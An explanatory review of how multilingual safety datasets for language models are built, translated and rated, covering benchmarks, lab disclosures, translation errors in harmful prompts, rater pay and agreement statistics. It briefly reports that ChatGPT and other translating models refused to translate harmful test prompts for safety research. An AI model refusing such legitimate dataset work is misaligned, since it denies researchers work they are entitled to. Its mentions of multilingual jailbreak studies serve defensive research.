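Mustafa and Wu's review gives the best count of how this data is produced. It covers 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. These are mostly test sets but include some training data, such as PolyGuard. Eight are fully native-authored, two are fully translated from English, two are fully synthetic and 25 are mixed.

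The mixed group is so broad that its count is little guide to how much of the data is translated. It includes PolyGuard, even though more than three-quarters of PolyGuard's samples are machine-translated. The reviewers also define native data broadly, since their top score covers text that researchers collected in the language as well as text they commissioned. When the second author independently re-scored 12 of the works, the two sets of scores agreed only weakly on how native the data was (a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers then tightened their definitions and rechecked all the scores.

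Low-resource languages were the main focus of only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks, compared with nine of the ten capability benchmarks, which test general understanding and reasoning. The difference may be exaggerated, because Mustafa and Wu included the capability benchmarks as examples of method and did not try to survey them all. But the capability benchmarks show that researchers can find and organise speakers of such languages when they have the money and the interest. For one of them, BharatBench, in-house linguists worked on 22 Indian languages.

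Yong and colleagues counted research papers instead of datasets. They searched conferences and workshops in computational linguistics for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety", and dropped the 28% of the results that had nothing to do with language model safety. These are the remaining papers by year:

| Year | English only | Other languages, alone or with English |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
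| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

The difference between the number of English-only papers and the number covering other languages grew from five in 2020 to 83 in 2024, which Yong and colleagues describe as a widening gap. But the English-only share of all papers barely changed in the last two years of that period, at 76% and 77%, because research in other languages was growing about as fast from a much lower base.

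Languages other than English are rarely studied on their own. Swahili and Telugu mostly appear in papers that cover many languages, and Afrikaans appears in only one paper, which covers about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers do not mention that they study English.

A count of papers indicates where researchers have been working, but it can't measure how much training data exists, since many papers reuse old data or produce none. Yong and colleagues add that most existing safety training data centres on English or Chinese. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a later review by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), still lists the availability of datasets among the field's challenges.

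### What labs disclose about their training data

Meta gave some figures in 2024 for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the multilingual data for supervised fine-tuning had four main sources:

- 44.2% came from existing datasets for other language tasks.
- 34.6% was translated reasoning data.
- 18.8% consisted of answers that the model generated to human-written prompts and that Meta then filtered.
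- 2.4% came directly from linguists and native speakers.

Meta says it tried to avoid machine translation, which can produce unnatural wording and introduce biases about names, gender and culture. It also did not want the model to see only tasks rooted in English-speaking culture. It made an exception for mathematical problems because their language is simple and the translations had few or no faults. These translated problems made up more than a third of the multilingual data.

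These percentages describe multilingual training in general, so they don't show how Meta produced its safety examples. Meta reports that what the model learned about safety in English did not readily carry over to other languages, and that it was essential to collect high-quality safety data for each one. Some languages needed more of their own data than others. For its internal safety tests, Meta used prompts written by native speakers and sometimes added translations of its English tests.

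Meta also built a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. Meta started with English training data, added data in other languages, and used Llama 3 to label answers that the model had generated. The classifier could therefore have learned some of Llama 3's mistakes about harm, although Meta used both people and Llama 3 to clean the data.

Meta's red-teamers found that lower-resource languages could lead to unsafe answers. They list a lack of safety fine-tuning data in those languages as one possible reason, along with poor generalisation and the low priority given to those languages in testing. This is more direct evidence than an outside test can provide, because Meta knew what was in its training data, but the report does not separate the effects of the three possible causes.

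Cohere's report on Command A, which supports 23 languages, says the company used its own annotators and specialist outside vendors to label safety data, and trained them in its definitions of safety. A language model then rephrased examples and wrote answers in the style of people with different identities and beliefs. Cohere notes that human-annotated data is more common in safety than in fields such as coding, where software can check the answers. Its multilingual training mix included safety data and drew on both human annotation and machine translation, so software may have translated some of the safety examples.

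Meta's and Cohere's accounts only partly match the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 statement that safety training outside English is rare and covers only a handful of languages. Llama 3's multilingual data focused on German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, which is close to that description. Cohere's safety data would cover more than a handful if it includes all 23 of the company's languages.

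### What suppliers disclose

RWS, which sells language services and AI data, published the undated case study *TrainAI powers tech leader’s AI data safety benchmarking* to promote its own work. An unnamed developer of language models hired RWS to audit safety data from three other major suppliers. The audit covered French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese.

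RWS reports that quality varied by supplier and language, and that its reviewers repeatedly found problems with spelling, grammar and fluency. It hid the suppliers' names from the reviewers to reduce bias. As many as 285 specialists took part, and they agreed with one another 96% of the time, slightly above the target of 90% to 95%. RWS sells similar data services, so it benefits if buyers worry about its competitors' work. The case study also includes no error rates, so readers can't judge how serious the problems were.

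Awkward grammar may indicate uncorrected machine translation, but hurried human writers make such mistakes too. RWS provides no figures on translation, so its audit doesn't show how much of the data was machine-translated. A supplier paid a fixed price per prompt keeps more of the money when software writes the first draft, and a buyer without fluent speakers on staff may not notice. Buyers therefore have reason to ask how each prompt was made, but this incentive isn't evidence that any particular supplier has passed off translations as original writing.

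### What companies have promised

In February 2026, several leading developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an AI summit in India, agreeing to work on the lack of multilingual tests. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, and the Indian organisations Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The commitments are voluntary, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

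One of the two commitments concerns data on how people use AI, and the other concerns multilingual evaluation. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry's description of the second, which is that organisations and governments are to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" that support evaluation in under-represented languages and cultures. These datasets are for testing models, so a company could help produce them without buying any new safety training data.

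Better tests could still lead to better training, because a lab that finds a high rate of unsafe responses in Telugu has a reason to reduce it. But *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluation is only part of the solution and that companies should also add training data in languages other than English. It recommends that companies regularly publish detailed results and let independent researchers run their own tests, so that the commitments do not become a formality.

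## What does machine translation do to a safety prompt?

Machine translation usually keeps the meaning of a safety prompt. When it fails, it can turn the prompt into a different request, change how threatening it sounds, or produce wording that no user would type. In a Stanford study of 1.9 million model responses, translation quality explained very little of the variation in safety between prompts, but severe errors probably caused some of the most extreme results. Almost all of this evidence comes from test data. In training data, a mistranslated prompt would also keep the label and answer meant for the original.

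### Lost meaning and lost slang

One of the English prompts in the MultiJail test set asks how to hot-wire a car (start it without the key, usually to steal it), but the Bengali version asks how to warm a car. Max Zhang and three colleagues at Stanford University report the error in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, for which native speakers compared some of MultiJail's translations with the English.

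If a supplier trained a model on the Bengali prompt paired with the refusal that the English one deserves, the model would learn to refuse a harmless question about a cold engine. It would see no Bengali example of the harmful request. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any. One bad example among thousands would probably have little effect. But software may translate an idiom the same way each time, so an English dataset with fifty prompts about hot-wiring could produce fifty copies of the mistake.

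MultiJail also has a prompt containing a slang verb for drugging someone's drink. The Chinese version asks about secretly drinking the drink, and the Bengali version also omits the drugging. Plainer English can be mistranslated too. A question about attacking a country with nuclear weapons became a question about letting a country build them in the Bengali version. The subject is still sensitive, but a model might reasonably answer with a history of arms control.

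MultiJail's creators say that native speakers translated it, so people rather than software may have made these mistakes. The mistakes are still a useful guide to what software can get wrong, because the English words have a common literal meaning and a less common harmful one.

### Softer and sharper threats

A translation can keep a prompt's subject but make the request sound less harmful. The Chinese version of the hot-wiring prompt asks how to connect a car's wires to start it. This is close to the original but sounds less like theft, and the native speaker gave it only 2 out of 5. *CREST*, which translated training data for a safety classifier, told the translating models to avoid "over-cleansing" that could make a sentence seem less harmful. This instruction is evidence that developers worry about softening, but it doesn't show that softening happens often.

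Published examples of translations that make a prompt sound more dangerous are harder to find. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) list shifts in toxicity among the known side effects of translation, but do not say that toxicity always falls. The severe errors that Zhang and colleagues describe all weaken or change the threat, possibly because the researchers searched among prompts that models handled less safely than expected. A translation that made a prompt sound more dangerous would tend to produce more refusals, so it would not appear in that search.

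If translation softens a harmful prompt, training the model to refuse it encourages over-refusal. If translation makes a harmless prompt read as harmful, training the model to answer it helpfully could be worse, because that would teach the model to comply with requests that read as harmful.

Some checks have found almost no softening. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic test set, native speakers audited 120 translations from Modern Standard Arabic into Egyptian Arabic. The average score for keeping the harmful intent was 4.98, close to the top of the scale. Translating between two varieties of Arabic is easier than translating English slang into Bengali. The audit also covered naturalness and authentic dialect, but the near-perfect scores it lists are only for meaning, harmful intent and grammar.

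### Wording that nobody would type

Translated text often sounds stiff even when it is accurate, a style linguists call "translationese". A model trained to refuse stiff prompts may refuse less reliably when a user makes the same request in ordinary language, though there is little direct evidence about this for safety training.

The best evidence concerns general training data. Mora and colleagues translated English prompts from real users into 12 languages spoken in Europe, then had a language model rewrite the translations to sound more natural. They fine-tuned the same base model on each version. An LLM judge preferred the answers of the model trained on the rewritten prompts in 57.7% of comparisons on difficult requests and 63.8% on creative writing. Scores on two multiple-choice tests barely changed (52.5% to 53.1% and 47.0% to 46.9%). More natural prompts therefore improved the model's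 writing much more than its knowledge. Deciding whether to refuse is a different skill from either, so we can't assume the result holds for safety prompts.

Human translators can also produce formal text, sometimes because they have been told to. *IndicSafe* asked its translators to use a formal or neutral register unless the context required something else. It also asked them to keep a mixture of commands, rhetorical questions and incomplete phrases, which would make the prompts more varied but not necessarily more colloquial.

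The most natural wording is not always obvious. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate harmless training data into eight languages. After a reviewer complained that the Hindi contained too many English words, the researchers told the model to use everyday Hindi, avoid formal vocabulary and leave nothing in Latin letters. The new text would suit a reader who knows no English, but it would leave out the Hindi that some people type in Latin letters or mix with English.

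### When the translating model refuses

ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe parts of SafetyBench. In early trials, language models also refused to translate so many of the 440 harmful English prompts in SORRY-Bench, a safety test set, that Hawkins and colleagues used Google Translate instead. Native speakers then read all 440 translations in each language and rewrote any with the wrong meaning.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a similar workaround for training data. A safety classifier first sorted the examples into safe and unsafe. Every unsafe example, about 5% of the dataset, then went to Google's conventional translation service, while a language model could translate the rest.

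Using Google to translate the harmful prompts avoids refusals by the translating model, but if another system translates the harmless ones, the two groups may differ in style as well as content. A model trained on them could learn to refuse prompts written in the style of Google's translations. The simplest way to avoid this would be to use the same system for both groups. Another is to give the translating model a template without the harmful words, as Neuwinger and colleagues did for MSafeTemp.

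Refusals are not a problem with every model. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to translate 300 harmful items into Chinese, and it declined only one. The result may depend on the model, the instructions and the language. Before relying on a model for translation, a producer should count its refusals and check which items are missing. If the model refuses only the most dangerous requests, the translated dataset will lack the most important examples.

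### What automatic quality scores miss

A million translations are too many for people to read, so producers often use software to score them. COMET, a program trained on people's ratings of translations, compares a new translation with the original and with a reference translation already known to be good. Needing a reference is a drawback for a new safety dataset, because a producer who already had good translations would not need machine translations. CometKiwi, a related program, needs only the original and the new translation.

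Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with native speakers' ratings of 315 prompts in each of three languages. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Language | COMET | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Thai | 0.253 | 0.270 |
| Chinese | 0.123 | 0.096 |

The researchers point out that the scores agreed with human ratings at least as well in Bengali as in the two languages with more text. That is reassuring about low-resource languages, but the agreement is weak in all three, perhaps partly because most of the translations were good. When nearly every translation deserves a 4 or 5, small differences of taste have a large effect on the ranking. Even so, a producer could not rely on such a score to find badly translated prompts.

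Translating "hot-wire" as "warm" is a small error that a score for the whole sentence can miss, even though it changes the prompt's correct label.

### What back-translation misses

Back-translation is another common check. Software translates the prompt into the target language, then translates the result back into English, and a person or program compares the two English versions. This lets a producer who can't read Bengali look for errors in a Bengali dataset.

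The comparison is often crude. Zhou and colleagues used a program that scores the two English versions from 0 to 1 by how many characters they share in matching stretches, and they warn that it does not measure meaning. By that formula, "how to warm a car" scores 0.79 against "how to hot-wire a car", while "how to start a car without a key", which keeps the meaning, scores only 0.57.

Translating a prompt back into English can also miss an error if a second error cancels it out. If software translates "drugs" into a Bengali word for medicine, it may translate that word back into "drugs". The two English versions would then match, even though the Bengali prompt asks about medicine.

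A good translation can also look bad because the translation back into English failed. Hawkins and colleagues had people check how well a translation model turned other languages into English, using 100 model answers per language. The translations were accurate for between 91% and 99% of the answers in six of the languages, but for only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. In those two languages, a strange back-translation would often result from an error in translating back into English.

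Strict filtering also discards many prompts. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) used back-translation to score machine-translated prompts in four African languages. They kept only those that scored well above average on three measures, which left 47 of the more than 300 prompts in MultiJail. A filter like this probably favours plain, literal prompts, so slang would be among the first things removed if a producer used it on training data.

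### How to separate a bad translation from an unsafe model

An unsafe answer in Bengali might come from a weak model, a difficult prompt, a general problem with Bengali, or a problem with that particular prompt in Bengali. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues sent MultiJail's 315 prompts, in ten languages, to 61 configurations of 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how random its answers are. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response was safe. On a sample of 300, one researcher agreed with its judgments 93% of the time and another agreed 97% of the time.

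The method comes from the design of exams, where statisticians estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. The chance of a safe response is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- **θ** (theta) is the model's general level of safety.
- **δ** (delta) adjusts that level for one model in one language.
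- **β** (beta) is the prompt's hardness, meaning how difficult it is to handle safely in English.
- **γ** (gamma) is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
- **τ** (tau) is the prompt-specific gap, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language after everything else has been taken into account.
- **α** (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
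- **σ** (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all set to zero.

Suppose a model has a safety level of 2, a prompt has a hardness of 0, and α is 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. If another language adds a difficulty of 0.5 to every prompt, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has a gap (τ) of 3 in that language, the chance falls to σ(−1.5), or 18%. A large τ therefore marks a prompt that gets safe responses less often in one language than the model's general safety and the language's general difficulty would predict.

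The data alone cannot separate a language's difficulty from its prompt gaps, because adding 1 to the difficulty and subtracting 1 from every gap would give the same predictions. The researchers therefore chose the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their gaps close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

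If translation makes every Javanese prompt slightly stiff, the formula counts most of that damage as the general difficulty of Javanese. The gap τ mainly captures translations that are unusually bad or good for their language.

### What the native speakers found

One native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated all 315 translations in their language, 945 in total. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. Together, these were 11% of the translations they rated, which came from a dataset described as natively translated. The guidelines told raters to choose the lower score when unsure, so a more lenient rater might have found fewer problems.

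Translations with better automatic scores tended to have slightly smaller gaps. The correlation was about −0.10, so the scores explained about 1% of the variation in τ. The correlation with the native speakers' ratings was only −0.01.

A low figure like this is compatible with severe damage to a few prompts. The average gap was 0.58 for translations rated 1 or 2, compared with 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5, but fewer than one pair in twenty had the lower ratings, which is too few to explain much of the variation across hundreds of prompts. Among the 50 largest gaps, the researchers found six severe mistranslations, when they would have expected about two by chance.

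The hot-wiring prompt had one of the largest gaps. In Bengali the gap was 8.20, and models responded safely only 43% of the time. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the judge may have marked some harmless advice about warming an engine as unsafe.

Mistranslation is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same prompt had a gap of 7.92 in Thai, although all six severe errors were in Bengali or Chinese. Its gap was also above 5 in Swahili, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian, but no native speaker rated those translations. Several translators may have had trouble with the same idiom. Or "hot-wire" may be such a clear sign of theft in English that models nearly always refuse, while even a good translation makes the theft less obvious.

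Native speakers also looked at 30 prompts that had very large gaps despite perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some prompts mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as the FBI or a Social Security number. In five of the 12, the threat came across differently, for example as less serious or less specific. Zhang and colleagues treat the mismatches as only a plausible cause because the sample was small. It would also help to know what share of perfectly translated prompts with ordinary gaps have the same mismatches. If it were also about 40%, the mismatches would not explain why some gaps are so large.

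### Why some models were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counting each model once, at its standard settings, six of 16 were least safe in English. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

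Translation cannot easily explain this difference, because all the models received the same prompts. The researchers also repeated the test with part of XSafety, which was machine-translated and then professionally proofread. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, and the group included eight more GPT configurations.

The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that if translation had made the prompts look unfamiliar, models should have been less safe outside English, whereas in these 22 configurations they were safer. But a bad translation can also remove the harm from a prompt, and a model that answers the new, harmless question would look safer.

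They checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese because it failed to understand the prompts. A language model found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of the answers, and removing those answers changed the unsafe response rates by less than one percentage point. English remained clearly the least safe. However, the check counted any answer that engaged with the prompt as a sign of understanding, so it could not detect prompts whose meaning had changed in translation. An answer in Bengali explaining how to warm a car would have passed if that was what the translated prompt said.

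### Is translation a minor cause or a hidden one?

On one reading of this evidence, translation quality is a minor cause of unsafe behaviour on average. The 1% figure supports this, and so does an experiment in *LASA* (2026), which presents a method for training models to recognise harmful meaning in any language. *LASA* trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on data translated by GPT-4o, Google Translate and NLLB, an open model from Meta. The choice of translator made almost no difference, as the unsafe response rate on MultiJail fell from 21.0% before training to 1.7%, 1.9% and 1.4% respectively.

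That experiment is the closest one here to a direct test of training data, but it covers only one model and one method. The method is designed to depend on a prompt's meaning more than its wording, and to work in low-resource languages missing from the training data, so ordinary fine-tuning might be more sensitive to bad translations. All three systems are also fairly good, and the experiment does not test a much worse one.

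Poor translation may instead hide unsafe behaviour by making prompts unintelligible. Marx and Dunaiski found that measured unsafe response rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu were about 12 to 13 percentage points higher when native speakers replaced the machine translations. But the speakers did more than translate, and the rate in English also rose by 15 points when people took over, so better translation may explain only part of the increase.

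Both readings may be right, each for a different degree of translation error. If moderate errors make a refusal less likely and severe ones leave nothing in the prompt that the model can usefully answer, a single correlation could be near zero even though translation matters in both cases.

The native speakers in the Stanford study rated Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Software has far less text from which to learn isiXhosa and isiZulu, which each make up about 0.001% or less of Common Crawl. The evidence favours the first reading for languages that software translates well. When software translates a language badly, a low unsafe response rate on the translated prompts is weak evidence that a model is safe.

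Neither reading makes it safe to ignore errors in training data. A garbled prompt paired with a refusal teaches a model little about harm, even if the same prompt would barely affect a test score. An average quality score doesn't show which prompts are garbled, but the prompt-specific gap could help a producer choose which prompts a fluent speaker should read first. In the Stanford data, the 50 prompts with the largest gaps contained about three times as many severe errors as a random 50 would have.

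## Who rates safety data in languages with few available raters?

In many languages only one or two fluent speakers rate a safety dataset, or a language model rates it and people check a sample. This happens even in languages with tens of millions of speakers. A rater has to read the language well, apply a safety policy that is often in English, tolerate unpleasant material and accept what the platform pays, and far fewer people meet all those conditions than speak the language. Suppliers don't publish who rated their commercial training data, so most of the evidence comes from test sets, job listings and journalism.

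### Why fluent raters are hard to find

When the instructions are in English, raters need good English as well as the language they are rating. *IndicSafe*, the South Asian test set, used 18 raters who were fluent in English and at least one of its 12 languages. Unless some raters covered several languages, at least six of the languages had only one rater each.

Raters may also need English to get hired. *Data Entry*, a listing from the data company Scale AI for Turkish writers on its Outlier platform, said that it would automatically reject any résumé not in English. That is reasonable if the instructions are in English, but it excludes people who speak only Turkish, who may be the best judges of how a Turkish prompt sounds to ordinary users.

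In 2023, *All Languages Matter* used two people to check 4,000 model answers in eight languages. The paper says they had bachelor's degrees and were proficient in English, which doesn't show that they could judge the answers in the other languages.

Dialects reduce the pool of raters further. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, but it has no standard written form and its speakers live under several legal systems. It was one of the ten languages in the Singapore-led government testing exercise that *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The Canadian team translated the test prompts into the Hong Kong variety, then judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts invalid, including one about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright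 in Canada since 2016. A Cantonese speaker in Malaysia might have found the wording odd and applied a different law.

The material can drive raters away. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an investigation by a non-profit that studies automated systems, mentions that content moderators in Kenya developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued Meta, whose platform they had moderated. Their work included violent images, which are probably harder to bear than text prompts. But a red-teaming dataset is meant to contain the worst requests people can think of, and in a language with only two raters, they have to read all of them.

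Many recruits also leave before they gain experience. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has trained new workers for at least five platforms, told reporters for an article published by the Pulitzer Center that more than 100 trainers in Kenya each had to put 100 people through a boot camp every week. He said most workers received no pay for their first month's work, and perhaps ten in every 100 stayed. This is one man's recollection and concerns online piecework in general, but it suggests how a platform could have thousands of recruits and still lack experienced raters.

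### Has the supply of people fallen behind the models?

Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026) that developers can extend a model to another language much faster than anyone can find and train people to evaluate it. He says better models make the problem worse, because software can score some simple tasks but an open-ended answer needs a person who can judge its fluency, accuracy, safety and cultural fit. He adds that many projects use people's labour briefly without paying them properly or building lasting expertise, so the next project has to start again.

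Marivate illustrates the shortage with these figures for Africa:

| | African languages |
|---|---|
| Spoken on the continent | 2,144 |
| With any speech recognition system | At least 150 |
| Covered by a major benchmark | 64 |
| Served by a regional language model | 20 |

These figures count languages that have some technology, not people who could rate safety data. A language may have no benchmark because nobody paid for one, even if hundreds of qualified speakers were willing to help. To show that the supply of raters has fallen behind, a researcher would need to count qualified raters over several years or record how long projects took to recruit them.

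The rest of the argument is also better as an explanation than as a measurement. Marivate chose representative papers instead of searching the literature systematically. He works in the African research community he describes, which gives him first-hand knowledge of the problem and a stake in more funding for it. He acknowledges that his evidence is strongest for Africa and invites researchers from other regions to challenge the idea.

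The government exercise offers some independent support. Government bodies should find it easier than most universities to recruit native speakers, but Vij and colleagues report that most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking.

### What the work pays

Pay for data work varies widely by language. Rest of World's *Why Silicon Valley's biggest AI developers are hiring poets* (2023) reported that Scale AI offered standard data workers $13.98 an hour in Japanese, while contractors in Telugu could earn only $1.43. Expert Japanese writers could earn up to $50. Also in 2023, Quartz reported that listings on Remotasks, a Scale AI platform, offered $3.24 to $4.51 an hour for Turkish and $15.50 for Catalan. Turkish has many more speakers than Catalan, but most Catalan speakers live in Spain, where wages are higher than in Turkey.

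More recent listings show a similar spread. Outlier's *Tamil (India) Freelance Writer* offers up to $5.50 an hour, while its *Fluent in Finnish?* offers up to $30 to people in Finland. Both describe the same three tasks: ranking a model's answers, writing a short story, and checking whether a model's text is accurate. Ranking answers produces preference data, though neither listing mentions safety. Outlier also seeks scientific and technical knowledge for the Finnish work, which might justify some of the difference. But Outlier's *Your Korean Conversational Skills Earn $31/hr While Shaping How AI Speaks Tomorrow* offers slightly more for Korean. The top rate is $20 in Outlier's *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*, $11 in its *Fluent in Malay?*, and $7.50 in Scale AI's *Bengali language Expert* (2026).

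Two people who speak the same language can also earn different amounts because of where they live. In 2023 Business Insider reported that Scale AI offered Spanish writers $18.50 an hour in Spain and up to $25 in the United States. The difference is larger for Telugu. Outlier's *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* advertised up to $7.50 an hour in India, mostly for voice and video work, while Prolific's *AI Trainer* offered Telugu speakers in the United States up to $24 an hour to judge how well a model captures emotion. CrowdGen's listing *Earn USD $2 per hour remotely* is for labelling Telugu audio. The tasks differ and some listings give only a maximum, so these rates cannot show whether pay for Telugu has improved since 2023.

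Some specialists can earn much more. micro1 offers $40 to $95 an hour for a *Kurdish Language Expert* working from Turkey, and Invisible Agency offers $8 to $65 for a *Turkish Language Specialist*. If the Kurdish rate is high because suitable people are scarce, the Tamil rate of $5.50 suggests that Outlier can find enough Tamil speakers at that price or doesn't need many. This is evidence against a simple shortage of people in India's largest languages. But listings don't show how good the applicants were, and a low rate may attract people who can read Tamil but can't apply a complicated policy.

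Many workers earn less than the advertised rate because platforms often don't pay for training. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a British worker whose rate was $15 an hour. He spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. A language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, counting unpaid time. These are individual estimates, and Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about them.

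Outlier also times each task. On some projects, workers who exceed the allotted overtime receive no pay for the task. A rater who stops to think about a borderline prompt or to reread an English policy could lose that pay.

Professional translators would make good raters, but their profession may be shrinking. Rest of World's *Turkey's translators are training the AI tools that will replace them* (2025) warns of weaker skills and fewer careers for all but elite scholars. Outlier also recruits Turkish writers to train AI. If fewer young people train as translators, suppliers may find it harder to hire raters who can spot a subtle mistranslation.

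### Accounts for sale

Pay depends on where a worker lives, so an account registered in a rich country is worth money. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people buying, selling and renting such accounts through Facebook and WhatsApp. The person doing the work connects through a residential proxy, a service that makes their internet traffic appear to come from a home in the account's country. The account holder keeps part of the pay.

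To test this market, one reporter posed as a Spaniard and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an Outlier account with his details. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification. He also tried to buy a ready-made account, paid $100, and never received it. The reporters then advertised for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings, and spoke to six who replied, all from Kenya. Jonathan, a man in Nairobi, said he had worked on an Italian account until the project ended. He sent images showing dates, project names and the address of an Italian proxy.

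Outlier did not directly answer whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were doing the work themselves. In a statement, it said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses technical safeguards, including fraud detection and signals from workers' behaviour. It also said it promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Some of what the reporters heard supports this, including another man's complaint that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

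The investigation shows that the country on an account does not prove where the rater lives or which languages they speak. A lab that orders ratings from "workers in Italy" could receive some from people who don't speak Italian. But AlgorithmWatch did not measure any effect on data quality or examine safety data. Jonathan said his expertise was in mathematical problem-solving, so his work on the Italian account may not have required much Italian. Several of the other people in the story were selling something, so they had a reason to exaggerate how easy the fraud was.

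Stricter location checks could remove good raters. A Telugu speaker in Hyderabad who rents an American account to earn more is breaking the rules but may be fluent. A live language test would be a better check of the skill the lab is paying for, especially if the supplier repeats it during the project.

### Quality control with one or two raters

With only one rater, nobody can measure agreement. The supplier can hide items with known answers among the real ones, but another fluent speaker has to prepare those answers. The supplier can also show the rater the same item twice to catch inconsistency. In the government exercise, raters occasionally changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. But a rater who consistently misunderstands the policy would pass this check.

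Two raters make it possible to calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two people rate the same 200 prompts, and each marks 160 of them (80%) as harmful:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: harmful** | 145 | 15 |
| **Rater A: harmless** | 15 | 25 |

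The raters agree on 170 prompts, or 85%. Two people who each marked 80% of the prompts as harmful at random would be expected to agree on 68%, because both would choose "harmful" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "harmless" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which means the raters achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

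Agreement was weakest on the harmless prompts. At least one rater chose "harmless" for 55 prompts, but the raters agreed on only 25 of those. In a training set, many of the disputed prompts would be the harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones and help prevent over-refusal.

Kappa also depends on the share of prompts that raters mark as harmful. If each rater had marked half of the prompts as harmful, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A buyer therefore can't use kappa alone to compare a Hausa dataset with a French one unless both have a similar share of harmful prompts.

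If a supplier saves money by having the second person rate only 50 of the prompts, the kappa figure becomes much less certain. With the same proportions, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to more than 0.8, which covers both poor and excellent labels.

When two raters disagree, a third can break the tie. Without a third, they can discuss the item, as the two raters for *All Languages Matter* did after rating separately. Discussion gives every item a final label, but those labels alone don't show which items were difficult, and the more confident rater may win most of the arguments.

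High agreement can be misleading too. If two raters paste every item into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they will agree almost perfectly, and kappa will mostly measure the chatbot's consistency. A supplier could check for this by comparing the raters' mistakes with those of popular chatbots, or by asking raters to explain a few of their decisions on a live call.

When projects do find several native speakers, they can get fairly consistent labels in low-resource languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) had native speakers label 100 model answers in each of nine languages and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The score was 0.86 in English, 0.72 in both German and Telugu, and 0.70 in Bengali. The labels were for test data, and a commercial project that pays less might not do as well.

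### Language models as raters

When human raters are unavailable, an LLM judge is the usual substitute. It costs less and works in any language the model can at least partly read. Its errors matter most in languages where few people can catch them.

In the government exercise, an LLM judge and human raters disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement |
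|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

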